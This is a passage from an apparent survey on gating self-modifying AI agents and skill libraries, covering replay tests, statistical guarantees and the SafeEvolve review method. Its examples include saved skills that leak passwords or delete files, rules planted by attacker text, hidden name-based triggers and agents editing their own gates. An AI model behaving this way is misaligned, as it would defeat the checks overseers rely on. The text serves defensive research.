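Agents vary from run to run, and the harness replays each case only once per round. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on replaying recorded agent runs, lists several reasons a replay can differ from the original, including that a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness and that tools may read outside data that has since changed. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would reach the same verdict, so some decisions near the 0.05 margin may be due to chance.

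A full round compares up to five sessions on at least four metrics, which gives 20 scores that could drop. If each score had an independent 3% chance of falling by 0.05 or more through noise alone, a harmless rule would fail in 46% of full rounds (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46). The 3% is only an illustration, but a strict test on noisy scores can reject good rules.

The choice of baseline adds a bias. The harness picks failure cases because they scored low and protects metrics because they scored high, but some of those scores will have been due to luck. On a second run with no new rule, the low scores would tend to rise and the high ones to fall. The 211 rejected rules show the same pattern, so some of them probably did no damage. A judge's small inconsistencies are unlikely to explain a drop of 0.60, but an agent that sometimes fails a task outright could produce one.

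*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reduces this bias by rerunning the current skill library on the test cases before judging a candidate. It uses up to 36 cases, half that the agent previously failed and half that it passed. A candidate must fix more cases than it breaks, and it may not fail more of the previously passed cases than the current library did in the rerun. Because the second condition compares totals, a candidate could still break one of those cases if it fixed another that the current library had started to fail. Applying the same method to a sample of the 211 rules, with several runs each, would show how many of the regressions are real.

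### When there was no replay

If replay is unavailable, or inconclusive after three attempts, the harness runs a forward trial instead. It leaves the candidate rule in force for the next three sessions and watches for the failure the rule was meant to fix. The rule stays if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. The trial has no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage to anything else.

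Passing this test is also weak evidence that the rule helps. Suppose a failure happens in one session in ten. Even if the rule does nothing about it, the next three sessions will all be clean with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, and the rule will pass. If there is no history to compare with, the harness assumes that the failure used to occur in every session, so one clean session out of three is enough to pass.

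The harness used the forward trial to decide on 1,503 of the 2,306 proposed rules (65%) and replay to decide on the other 803. It admitted 1,244 rules in total, 824 of them through the forward trial, so about two thirds of the admitted rules had not passed the protected-case test that is the paper's main subject.

The harness ran no replays on Terminal-Bench, because testing one candidate would have meant rebuilding the task's whole environment. It admitted all 70 rules proposed there. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, a mistake in how the replay limit counted steps cut many replays short. The lack of replay on Terminal-Bench is more worrying for saved code, since agents are most likely to save and reuse scripts in command-line work.

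### Did the agents get better?

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, by between 0.004 and 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero only for GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, which gained 0.022, and Claude Sonnet 5 on the retail tasks, which gained 0.032. About one interval in 16 would exclude zero even if the harness had no effect. Gains in all 16 pairs are still unlikely to be due to chance, although the pairs share tasks and models and so are not independent.

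The comparison does not isolate the effect of the admission test. Agents with the harness also received notices about their mistakes, usually took more turns and cost more to run. Terminal-Bench scores rose for all four models even though the admission test rejected nothing there. Tayebati and colleagues say the main missing experiment would admit every proposed rule immediately and keep everything else the same.

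Two other studies come closer to that experiment. When Moll and colleagues removed validation from their method, writing skills worked no better than having none. The full method raised one model's score from 40.6% to 88.8% on a benchmark of tasks with electronic health records. Tang and colleagues found that average damage to previously solved tasks was 1.3% with their archive of past successes and 5.2% without it. Both studies tested written guidance, so the evidence for gates is reasonably good for text, but gates remain largely untested for stored code.

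During development, the judging models wrongly penalised agents for using the harness's own read-only tools, and 14% of the sampled explanations cited those calls as faults. New instructions to the judges cut this to 0.17%. The benchmarks' own graders produced the reported task scores, so the bias could not inflate those directly. But the harness uses the judges' metrics both to raise alarms and to evaluate repairs. A judge that penalises a harmless action could therefore prompt a rule against it and then score the rule as an improvement.

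Oversight also made the work more expensive, with task and repair together costing 1.72 times as much as running the agents alone. Tayebati and colleagues put the increase in running time at roughly 1.7 to 7 times, but their cost table includes a larger increase, from 20 to 175 seconds per trial. Most of the delay comes from waiting for scores after each turn, so a system that tested rules overnight might avoid much of it.

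### Choosing which successes to protect

The harness checks at most two protected cases per round and does not rank them by relevance to the candidate, so it can miss damage that other cases would expose. If a library held 100 saved cases and only one would expose the damage, a random draw of two would catch it 2% of the time. The 211 rejections came from this sparse coverage, so the true number of harmful side effects could be higher, even if some of the 211 are noise.

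Tang and colleagues replay 16 cases from past successes that resemble the situation the lesson came from. They add 16 cases meant to prove the lesson wrong, including decoys that look like situations where the lesson applies but call for different behaviour. For the disk-clearing script, a good decoy would be a project whose "output" folder holds the only copy of someone's results. Removing the second set raised the share of harmful updates from 3.6% to 10.6%, so the extra replays seem worth running.

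However, tests chosen because they resemble the original mistake can miss the damage a change causes. A rule about confirming deletions came from a mistake made with a user present, but it caused damage in a nightly job, where nobody was there to confirm. *CASPER* (2026) instead uses logs of what the agent did to estimate which groups of tests a change is most likely to affect. It also judges related cases as a group, since one failure from an unpredictable system is weak evidence. A sensible selection would probably include the cases most likely to break and a few picked at random.

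When the change is to code, an agent can also choose tests by how they relate to the change. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes coding agents that ask a model which existing tests relate to a proposed patch, then reject the patch if it breaks one of them. The model can miss a relevant test or pick an irrelevant one. Program analysis can instead trace which functions call the changed code, although according to the survey, the available techniques for Python are not fully reliable either. For a skill library, the same approach could find every stored skill that calls a revised script and replay the tasks that used those skills, but it would not work for rules written in prose, which have no calls to trace.

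### What a safety test would need

The Self-Healing Harness measures whether an agent works reliably, mainly by scoring task completion, coherence, tool choice and tool inputs. The Git hook from *Practice Makes Unsafe* could do well on all four while sending passwords to an outside address, because the user asked to sync the settings, and nothing in the admission rule would stop it.

The most basic addition is a record of harmful effects, such as which files the agent deleted, what data left the machine and which permissions it used. Ordinary software can check many of these without a judging model. Tayebati and colleagues note that safety or permission signals could pass through the harness's outcome check and come under the same rule. *ETA* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical environments, describes a similar gate that compares each update with the current version on held-out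 tasks and rejects any "safety or contract regression". The model can't rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules.

A safety test needs fixed limits as well as comparisons with the past, because a comparison only catches regressions. If the agent leaked a password in the original session and leaks it again in the replay, its safety score has not fallen. A tolerance of 0.05 also makes little sense for the worst outcomes.

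The test set would also need tasks in which a bad rule could do serious harm, because ordinary past work contains few of them. These tasks should include innocent requests in a fresh session, like those in SkillMisevo-Bench, and each should be run enough times to detect rare failures. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows how limits on estimated gains and losses can give a guarantee that holds with high probability, but only for what the scores measure.

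Forward trials are a poor substitute for replay when testing safety, because the candidate acts on real work before its evaluation is finished. A dangerous rule could delete the files that would have shown it was dangerous. If replay is impossible, it is safer to leave the candidate out or confine it to a sandbox.

Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent does not try to get around the gate, manipulate the evaluator or write a change whose harm the metrics miss. An agent can break this assumption without intending to, because text from an attacker can shape what it proposes. A rule that causes harm only when a certain customer's name appears will pass every replay that doesn't contain the name. More replays of past work won't fix that, so someone independent of the agent also has to examine the rule itself.

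For executable skills, the harness would also have to confirm that the agent ran the stored code during the replay, since a clean run that never used the script is no evidence about it. Replaying the whole agent can reveal a sound tool used in the wrong situation, which testing the code alone would miss. Such misuse accounted for nearly half of the unsafe runs that Shao and colleagues found. But a script that deletes files needs a fresh copy of those files before each replay, and the need for this kind of rebuilding ruled out replay on Terminal-Bench.

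## Proofs, statistical guarantees and how much testing is enough

Replays show how a candidate performs on a handful of past tasks, but not how much evidence would justify a claim about future ones. The strictest possible standard is a mathematical proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed requiring one in *Gödel Machines*, first released in 2003. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, the average of some numerical goal over all possible futures.

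### Waiting for a proof

The machine starts with a list of axioms, statements it takes as true. According to *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), a later overview by Schmidhuber, the axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the goal. A component called the proof searcher works through possible proofs, each paired with a program that would rewrite the machine's software. When it finds a proof that running the program would increase utility, the machine runs it, which may even destroy the proof searcher.

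Before a Gödel machine rewrites its code, it must prove that the new code is better than the old and that it would gain nothing by keeping the old code for now and searching for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, because a small improvement can't prevent a larger one. This guarantee depends on the machine's axioms being true.

For the disk-clearing script, the axioms would have to cover what every future "output" folder contains, which files have a backup, and how much their owners would mind losing them. A developer could add the axiom that such folders hold only temporary files. The proof would then be valid, but the script would still delete the results of a six-month experiment if a project kept them in an "output" folder. Written procedures raise a further problem because their effect depends on how a language model interprets them, and nobody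 has axioms that would let us prove how it will.

Narrower proofs are more realistic. A programmer might prove that the script never deletes anything outside the folder it receives as input. This proof would cover every possible input, which no number of tests can do, but it wouldn't show that the agent had chosen the right folder.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber remarks that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans will not find one either. This seems right only for rewrites that can be proved useful. Developers improve software every day using tests, and an agent that waited for proofs would save almost none of the tools it writes.

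### A budget for false acceptances

In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test. Their Statistical Gödel Machine separates proposing a change from confirming it. The proposer can use any search method and a few quick trials to pick a promising candidate. The system then freezes the candidate, the current version and the rules of the test, and collects fresh data by running both versions on the same cases. It adopts the candidate only if these data give strong enough evidence that it performs better on average.

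Fresh data matter because if an agent tries twenty variants and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score is probably luck. The trials used to choose the variant can't also serve as unbiased evidence that it is better.

Repeated testing creates another problem. Suppose an agent proposes 50 useless changes, and each faces an independent test with a 5% chance of passing something useless. The chance that at least one gets through is

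1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92,

or about 92%. SGM deals with this by giving the whole series of tests a fixed error budget. One way to divide a budget of 0.05 is to allow test number *t* an error probability of

α*ₜ* = 0.05 × 6 / (π²*t*²).

The first test then gets an allowance of about 0.030, the second 0.0076 and the tenth 0.0003. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the allowances never total more than 0.05, however many tests the agent runs. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the tests influence one another, provided each test is valid given everything that happened before it. A failed confirmation uses up its allowance, but a proposal that never reaches confirmation uses none.

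The price is that later candidates need stronger evidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded scores is likely to stray from its true value, gives a rough idea of how much. If task scores run from 0 to 1 and the candidate's average gain in the test is *g*, acceptance at level α requires more than

*n* = 2 ln(1/α) / *g*²

paired runs. A gain of 0.10 needs 699 pairs on the first test, 1,620 on the tenth and 2,541 on the hundredth. Less conservative tests need fewer, but the scale is still far from that of the Self-Healing Harness, which replays at most five sessions once each.

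*PACE* (2026) limits the error rate of each decision rather than of the whole run. Its gate tests every candidate at the same significance level and is "anytime-valid", meaning that it can check the evidence after each pair of runs and stop early without raising the error rate. The paper reports that a correction across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the one real improvement, so the gate does not use one. That may be a sensible choice for prompt edits that are easy to undo, but it is harder to defend for scripts that delete files, where one wrong admission can do permanent damage.

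### What the caution costs

Wu and colleagues tested SGM on numerical software, simulated proposals and image classifiers, not on language-model agents or saved skills. In the numerical experiment, the system chose settings for a program that approximates integrals. When it adopted whatever looked good in quick trials, 76.5% of 2,000 runs contained at least one false acceptance. SGM had no false acceptances and raised the program's final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that ran a confirmation test on every candidate at a fixed 5% threshold also had no false acceptances, and it needed slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. With a stricter accuracy requirement, using the quick trials alone produced no false acceptances and the same success rate as SGM, with about a third of the evaluations.

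The simulations show more clearly what SGM misses. Each run had a mix of 40 beneficial, useless and harmful proposals, and each confirmation test could use at most 512 observations. The table compares SGM with the flat 5% rule when the larger of two possible improvements was 0.25 or 0.10.

| Larger improvement | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Improvements accepted per run | Improvements missed per run |
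|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Flat 5% | 3.95% | 5.36 | 12.39 |
| 0.25 | SGM | 0.15% | 5.03 | 12.72 |
| 0.10 | Flat 5% | 3.95% | 1.30 | 16.44 |
| 0.10 | SGM | 0.15% | 0.32 | 17.43 |

When improvements were small, SGM missed 98% of them and accepted about a quarter as many as the flat rule did. In return, it kept out changes that were nearly all useless rather than harmful, since the flat rule accepted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000. Neither rule came near the 92% from the earlier calculation, because only about 12 of the 40 proposals were useless, the initial trials removed most of those, and the confirmation test was stricter than its nominal 5%.

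A better statistical test would recover only some of the missed improvements. By the tenth confirmation, SGM had a 4.6% chance of accepting a true gain of 0.10. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test could exceed 14.6% with the same data and error allowance. They also prove that, with a fixed cap on observations of this kind, the system will almost surely stop accepting changes at some point, though the proof gives no useful estimate of when.

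The image-classifier experiment had only two confirmation tests. In the first, on 25,000 paired draws, a model trained further at a lower learning rate was 11.9 points more accurate than its parent, and SGM adopted it. The second candidate had gained 0.4 points in development but was 0.02 points less accurate than the existing model in confirmation, so SGM kept the existing model. Both decisions were correct behavior for the system, but two decisions are too few to establish a long-run error rate.

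The first version of the paper also reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on another image benchmark. The revised version attributes that figure to a different baseline and gives 1.5 points for the matched comparison. It also no longer counts two other gains as certified, because the published bounds didn't support them. A guarantee of this kind can therefore fail because of bookkeeping errors as well as chance.

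*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* reports the one relevant experiment with saved code, in which an agent made lasting changes to the Python code of its own harness for data-science problems. Three methods of generating changes produced 288 outputs, and the gate, which had 48 validation tasks in each setting, approved two. When the researchers ran the outputs again on other tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on the method. Those shares are uncertain (the interval for the lowest runs from 3% to 48%), but they suggest that the gate rejected many good changes.

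In one case, the gate rejected a good change for lack of data. It required strong evidence that repairs to failed tasks would add at least 0.05 to the overall score. The estimate was 0.146, but with so few tasks the lower confidence bound was 0.038. Further runs supported a contribution of at least 0.055. The same paper proves that telling a real gain from a loss gets harder as an agent improves. In the worst case, halving the remaining room for improvement at least doubles a lower limit on the testing required.

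### A certified gain can still be dangerous

The certificate covers only the objective that the test measures. Wu and colleagues write that their result does not bound "catastrophic tail losses", so a tool with a good average score can still occasionally cause a disaster. If the disk-clearing script raises the task score by 0.05 on 999 tasks out of 1,000 and lowers it from 1 to 0 on the remaining one, the average gain is 0.049, and with enough data SGM would accept the script.

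The statistical tests also need scores with a fixed minimum and maximum, so losing six months of work can count for no more than any other total failure. A developer could lower the score for harmful outcomes, but a large enough benefit elsewhere would still outweigh them. SGM therefore certifies only usefulness unless harm is measured separately and has its own limit.

The simplest separate test runs the candidate many times and counts the harmful outcomes. If trials are independent and each has probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean series rules out, at 95% confidence, any harm rate that would produce such a series less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

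| Clean trials in a row | Harm rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | Above 78% |
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

Two clean trials are thus compatible with a skill that does harm three times out of four, and the Self-Healing Harness replays at most two protected cases in a round. If the test plan allows one harmful outcome, excluding a 1% rate of harm takes 473 trials. The developer has to choose that plan beforehand, because adding trials until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the calculation.

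The same error budget can cover harm tests on a series of candidates. If an agent proposes ten scripts that each do harm in 1% of trials, each script has about a 5% chance of passing a 299-trial test, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Under the shrinking schedule, the first script needs 348 trials without harm and the tenth needs 806.

The acceptable rate of harmful outcomes depends on how often the skill will run. To keep the chance of any harmful outcome below 5% over 1,000 uses, the rate has to be below about 0.005%. Ruling out a higher rate takes around 58,400 trials with no harmful outcome, or 58 for every planned use, and few developers would run that many. If a skill runs often and can do serious damage, trial runs alone are unlikely to be enough, and it makes more sense to restrict what the skill can damage.

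### When 300 trials are not 300 trials

These figures assume that the trials are independent and representative of later use, and both assumptions are hard to satisfy. SkillOpt caused no new-session harm in SkillMisevo-Bench, which tested it on 75 tasks with each of four agents. If these were 300 independent trials, the result would exclude harm rates above 1%. The evidence is weaker than that because the four agents faced the same tasks and each group of three tasks shared a skill library. The tasks also weren't a random sample of any user's work, so they may not represent later use.

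Running the disk script 300 times on one test machine would be even weaker evidence, because all 300 trials would share one company's way of naming folders. Trials on 300 projects at different companies would be much better.

The check for harm also has to be reliable. If it detects only half of the harmful outcomes, 299 clean results exclude harm rates above about 2%, not 1%. File deletions are easy to record, but the check may miss a leak that looks like an ordinary upload.

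Targeted tests can save a lot of work, but only for dangers that someone has thought of. Suppose a developer has good reason to think that at most one project in 100 keeps its only results in "output". Fifty-nine clean trials on such projects would exclude a harm rate above 5% among them, so they would add at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall harm rate. Reaching the same limit with randomly chosen projects would take about 6,000 clean trials.

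### The Two-Gate rule

SGM accounts for the chance of error separately for each test. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a way to account for it once, in advance, for every version the agent could become. They worry that an agent which keeps editing itself until it does well on a fixed set of tests may be fitting the quirks of those tests.

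How easily this happens depends on capacity, the range of behaviours available to the agent. A common measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can sort into two groups in every possible way. Polynomials of degree three, for instance, can do this for any four points on a line. If the agent can keep raising the degree, it can match any finite set of data, including the noise, so a perfect score on that data is no longer evidence of how it will perform on new cases.

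Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can learn reliably from limited data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all versions it could reach by changing itself has a bounded VC dimension. The bound has to cover the whole set because an agent that stores one fixed lookup table is very simple at any given moment, but can match any data if it can swap that table for any other.

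Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these conditions:

- Validation: *R̂*(new) ≤ *R̂*(old) − (2ε + τ)
- Capacity: the new version belongs to a family, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most *K*

Here *R̂* is the error rate on a validation set, and τ is the real improvement each change must deliver. ε is a margin for sampling error, large enough that, with high probability, every member of the family has a validation error within ε of its true error. It appears twice because the validation set may overstate the old version's error and understate the new one's. With ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.02, the validation error has to fall by at least 0.12.

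If the theorem's assumptions hold, then with high probability every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. The final version's error is also at most roughly √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*m*) above the lowest possible in its class, where *m* is the number of training examples and δ is the allowed chance that this part of the guarantee fails. The first result limits the number of accepted changes. With τ = 0.02, an agent that starts with an error of 0.30, in a family whose best member has an error of 0.10, can make at most ten. The agent can reuse the same validation set throughout, because ε already covers the whole family.

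The assumptions are demanding. The training and validation examples must be independent draws from one unchanging source, and losses must lie between 0 and 1. The developer must choose the family, the cap and the margins before seeing the validation results. Within each version, the learner must pick the predictor that best fits the training data. If the agent can change several parts of itself, the cap must cover every combination. Agents that save skills break several of these conditions, since their tasks change over time and they write skills without searching a defined class for the best fit.

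### What a cap could mean for a skill library

Wang and colleagues mention tool libraries only in their outlook, so applying the rule to one is an inference. A simpler textbook bound shows how it might work. Suppose the library can take only |*H*| possible forms, all defined before testing begins. To estimate the error rate of every form to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

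*n* ≥ ln(2|*H*|/δ) / (2ε²)

independent test tasks. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading result for any one form to 2e^(−2*n*ε²), and multiplying by |*H*| covers them all. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound gives these figures:

| What the library may contain | Possible forms | Test tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of skills | 1 | 738 |
| Any selection from 20 fixed skills | 2²⁰, about a million | 3,511 |
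| Any selection from 100 fixed skills | 2¹⁰⁰ | 14,601 |
| Any one script of 1,000 bytes | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ | About 1.1 million |

The required testing is practical when the agent chooses from a fixed catalogue, at least where tasks take few resources to run, but not when it can write anything it likes, even a single short script. The last figure is very pessimistic, because nearly all of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible files are gibberish that no model would write. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that modern learning systems often do far better than such worst-case bounds predict. The table is more useful for comparing how much more testing each extra freedom would need if the guarantee had to hold in every case.

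This bound can also be applied to rates of harm, and a stricter rule then needs fewer test tasks. Suppose the gate rejects any version of the library that does harm on even one test task. Then 1,678 tasks are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that none of the roughly one million possible selections from 20 skills passes with a harm rate of 1% or more. Estimating all their harm rates to within one percentage point would take about 88,000 tasks. The smaller test still requires a reliable check for harm and tasks that represent later use.

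A developer could cap the number of skills in a real library or their total size. Wang and colleagues warn that such stand-ins for capacity may be loose or hard to maintain when an agent combines components. For example, a cap on the number of skills does not stop the agent from making each one longer.

### When the agent influences its own test

The guarantees become less secure if the agent produces the data or the evaluator that the gate relies on. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that when a theorem's assumptions are broken, the gate may still work, but the certificate no longer proves that it does. His system extends SGM to changes in an agent's harness and adds a correction for how each change alters the agent's later data. He leaves open whether the original guarantees still hold in this setting.

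Sengupta also left that gate out of his live runs on software issues because it took too long, so those runs provide no evidence about the gate. Other parts of the system raised the number of solved issues from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs.

An agent that can edit the gate is a more direct threat, because it could lower the margin, raise the cap or replace the test tasks. Wang and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the gate stays fixed or any change to it preserves the same cap. In a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that the gate should be somewhere the agent can't edit, such as an external approval system or a protected runtime monitor.

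They would also have the gate reject changes that make the agent harder to correct later, even if its current behaviour is good. Their evidence for this danger is a small experiment with a simple classifier. Training past a set limit left its accuracy almost unchanged (91.7% and 91.5%), while the benefit of a fixed amount of corrective training fell from 0.50 to 0.44 percentage points. That difference is small compared with the reported spread of more than 0.3 points in each figure, and a classifier is very different from an agent with a skill library. The argument for keeping the gate out of the agent's control doesn't depend on this result, because every guarantee described here assumes the test's rules stay in force.

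## Reviewing the code and choosing who approves it

A reviewer reading a file may take only seconds to spot a trigger that no replay contained, such as a certain customer's name. Reading a file also takes far less work than running thousands of trials. But a review only helps if the reviewer notices what is wrong and has the power to reject the candidate.

### What a content review looks for

A content reviewer first checks what the item does, regardless of its title. The Git hook from the earlier example has a title about syncing configuration, but it reads the local environment files and posts their contents to an outside address. The reviewer then asks which steps go beyond the item's purpose. Syncing settings doesn't require sending passwords to an outside address, so that step stands out. The disk-clearing script is harder to judge this way because its whole purpose is to delete files,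 so the reviewer has to check how it decides which files it may delete.

A reviewer also needs to know how broadly the item applies, since a step that was acceptable on one test machine may be dangerous on others. Mao and colleagues had a model rate the breadth of unsafe skills from 1, for an unsafe step limited to the original task, to 5, for an unconditional rule covering any matching task. Most combinations of agent and saving method averaged about 3, meaning a conditional rule for a whole class of tasks. Skills with high ratings don't always cause harm. SkillOpt's unsafe skills on OpenClaw had the highest average in the experiment, 4.88, but were never retrieved in the new-session tasks.

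Some faults are visible only in a skill's lineage, the record of where it came from and how it was revised, audited and used. Suppose a procedure once required the agent to ask before sending anything off the machine, and a later revision dropped that line. The new text looks complete, so a reviewer can spot the missing check only by comparing it with the old version. This matters for methods such as AutoSkill, which merge new experience into existing skills. Lineage can also show that a skill came from a session in which the agent read an untrusted web page.

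Even a careful reviewer can miss an unsafe step. The judging model rated how legitimate each unsafe skill would look to a reviewer, with 4 out of 5 meaning that only a security-focused reviewer would be suspicious. The unsafe skills from AutoSkill and SkillsVote averaged between 3.99 and 4.19 on all four agents. A developer who skims proposed skills would probably approve many of the unsafe ones.

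### How SafeEvolve reviews a skill

SafeEvolve, the remedy that Mao and colleagues propose, wraps around an existing method for saving skills. It reviews each skill when the method writes it and collects further evidence when later tasks use it:

1. The saving method proposes a candidate. A critic, which is a language model with its own instructions, reads the candidate along with the task it came from and its lineage.
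2. The critic gives a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages. It looks for rules that reach too far, instructions to skip a check, unauthorised privileges, irreversible actions, transfers to untrusted destinations and unsafe handling of secrets.
3. A second component, the deleter, removes the marked passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything.
4. The critic scores the edited version, which replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. The deleter gets at most two attempts.
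5. If neither attempt succeeds, the original candidate enters the library anyway, with the critic's audit attached to its lineage.
6. On later tasks, SafeEvolve ranks skills by estimated usefulness minus risk. If a task ends in harm, the outcome counts against every skill the agent retrieved for it. A skill retires after two harmful uses, or sooner if its risk reaches 0.6. Skills that prove unhelpful also retire.

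The critic therefore can't refuse a candidate. If it gives a skill a risk score of 0.5 and the deleter can't improve the skill, the skill still goes into the library, and later tasks can retrieve it. This protects useful skills from a mistaken critic, but SafeEvolve has to wait for some skills to do harm before removing them. Two harmful uses may be tolerable if the harm is a badly formatted report, but not if the first use deletes the only copy of someone's results.

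Evidence from use would also build up more slowly outside the benchmark. With AutoSkill, the researchers recorded 110 harmful outcomes on tasks where the agent had retrieved a skill. Based on the harm rates in the same paper, at most 20 of these came from innocent tasks and at least 90 from malicious ones. An agent with mostly careful users would meet few malicious tasks, so an unsafe skill could stay in its library for a long time. Someone or something would also have to recognise each harmful outcome.

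The ban on adding text presumably stops the deleter from writing new instructions that nobody has reviewed. It works for the Git hook, where the deleter could cut the step that sends data out and leave the rest. But deletion can't fix an omission, such as the missing check on file paths in the unsafe archive tools from Shao and colleagues' experiments. The critic is also instructed not to penalise a skill merely for lacking defensive wording. That should reduce false alarms, but it might also let the disk-clearing script pass.

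These experiments again tested written procedures. Deletion is riskier in executable code because removing one line can change what the remaining lines do, and checking that the file still loads would not reveal that change.

### How the remedies compare

Mao and colleagues compared SafeEvolve with several alternative remedies on OpenClaw, using AutoSkill and EvoSkill as the saving methods. They ran each remedy on the 75 new-session tasks of SkillMisevo-Bench once with each saving method, for 150 runs per remedy.

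The usefulness-only method from the earlier OpenClaw experiment is one alternative, and it works without access to a skill's content. SecureClaw audits an OpenClaw installation and tightens its settings using fixed rules. ClawKeeper combines safety instructions, plugins that act while the agent runs, and a separate watcher. SafeEvolve-UP, a variant of SafeEvolve designed to preserve usefulness, replays each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks and accepts the repair only if the skill remains useful enough. Otherwise, it quarantines the original skill, which someone can later reverse.

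The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Remedy | Harmful tasks, AutoSkill (of 75) | Harmful tasks, EvoSkill (of 75) | Harmful tasks, total (of 150) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 21 | 32 | 53.3% |
| Usefulness signals only | 12 | 0 | 12 | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 11 | 0 | 11 | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 7 | 0 | 7 | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 5 | 1 | 6 | 40.7% |
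| SafeEvolve-UP | 6 | 2 | 8 | 52.0% |

The totals seem to weaken the case for a separate safety criterion. Usefulness signals alone prevented 20 of the 32 harmful outcomes, leaving 12, and the agent completed more work than under any other remedy. SecureClaw, SafeEvolve and SafeEvolve-UP differ by only one or two harmful tasks, which is too little to rank them. Even the gap between 6 and 12 could be chance, since a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.15, and that test treats the tasks as independent, which they aren't.

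The results for each saving method are better evidence for separate criteria. Usefulness signals helped only with EvoSkill, where every remedy left at most two harmful tasks. With AutoSkill, whose unsafe skills may also have been helpful, usefulness signals didn't reduce harm, while SafeEvolve cut the number of harmful tasks from 11 to 5. These numbers are also small, but a developer can't know in advance which kind of unsafe skill a saving method will produce.

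The retrieval results also support using separate criteria. With usefulness signals alone, the agent retrieved an unsafe skill on 46 of the 150 tasks, compared with 53 with no remedy and 13 with SafeEvolve. So most of the danger was still in the library, even though it led to harm less often on these tasks.

The agent may have done less harm under SafeEvolve partly because it completed fewer tasks. It completed 61 tasks under SafeEvolve and had 6 harmful ones, or about one for every ten completed. With usefulness signals alone, it completed 108 and had 12 harmful ones, or about one for every nine. These ratios are rough because an agent can do harm on a task it fails to complete, but they make the difference between 6 and 12 less impressive. SecureClaw had one harmful task for every 13 completed.

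OpenClaw was safer still with saving switched off. It did harm on one new-session task in 75, but according to the independent judging model it completed only 24% of these tasks. SafeEvolve kept some of the benefit of a skill library while rarely doing harm. The comparison supports judging safety separately from usefulness, but gives only weak support for choosing SafeEvolve over SecureClaw's fixed rules.

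### Which parts of SafeEvolve mattered

The researchers also removed SafeEvolve's components one at a time and ran the same tasks again:

| Version | Harmful new-session tasks (of 150) | Harmful innocent tasks during learning (of 450) | New-session tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeEvolve | 6 | 20 | 40.7% |
| Without the deleter | 11 | 24 | 44.7% |
| Without counting harmful outcomes against skills | 6 | 37 | 32.0% |
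| Without retirement for safety | 8 | 25 | 60.7% |

Removing the deleter raised harm in new sessions the most. The increase occurred only with AutoSkill, where the deleter had made 29 repairs, compared with 3 for EvoSkill. The critic's risk score for the repaired skills fell by an average of 0.53 with AutoSkill and 0.40 with EvoSkill. This is weak evidence that the skills became safe, because the critic was scoring the removal of faults it had identified itself.

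Counting harmful outcomes against skills did not change harm in new sessions, but leaving it out nearly doubled harm on innocent tasks during the learning phase. The learning phase has three times as many tasks as the new sessions, so its result is probably one of the more reliable in the table.

Retiring skills seems to sacrifice many completed tasks for a small reduction in harm. Without retirement, the agent completed 30 more tasks and did harm on two more. One likely reason is that SafeEvolve counted a harmful outcome against every skill the agent retrieved for the task, including any that had nothing to do with the harm. EvoSkill loads all of its active skills for every task, so two harmful outcomes could retire the whole library. SafeEvolve-UP is more gradual. It first lowers a skill's rank, then quarantines it, then retires it. It completed 17 more tasks than SafeEvolve and did harm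 on two more.

Mao and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for a standard build pipeline that reports on its own progress. With AutoSkill alone, the agent retrieved a saved convention and added a command that sent out the machine's whole environment. With SafeEvolve, it wrote a pipeline that sent nothing out. The review didn't keep unsafe skills from being written, since two of the four written in the SafeEvolve episode were still unsafe. The user was protected because the agent retrieved neither of them in the new session.

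### When an agent could approve its own changes

A critic's warning has little force if the agent can ignore it, so someone has to decide who makes the final choice. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an idealised agent could safely make it. In the paper's model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the agent's policy for the next step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. In a second version, the agent selects its next utility function instead, which is the numerical goal by which it judges what happens.

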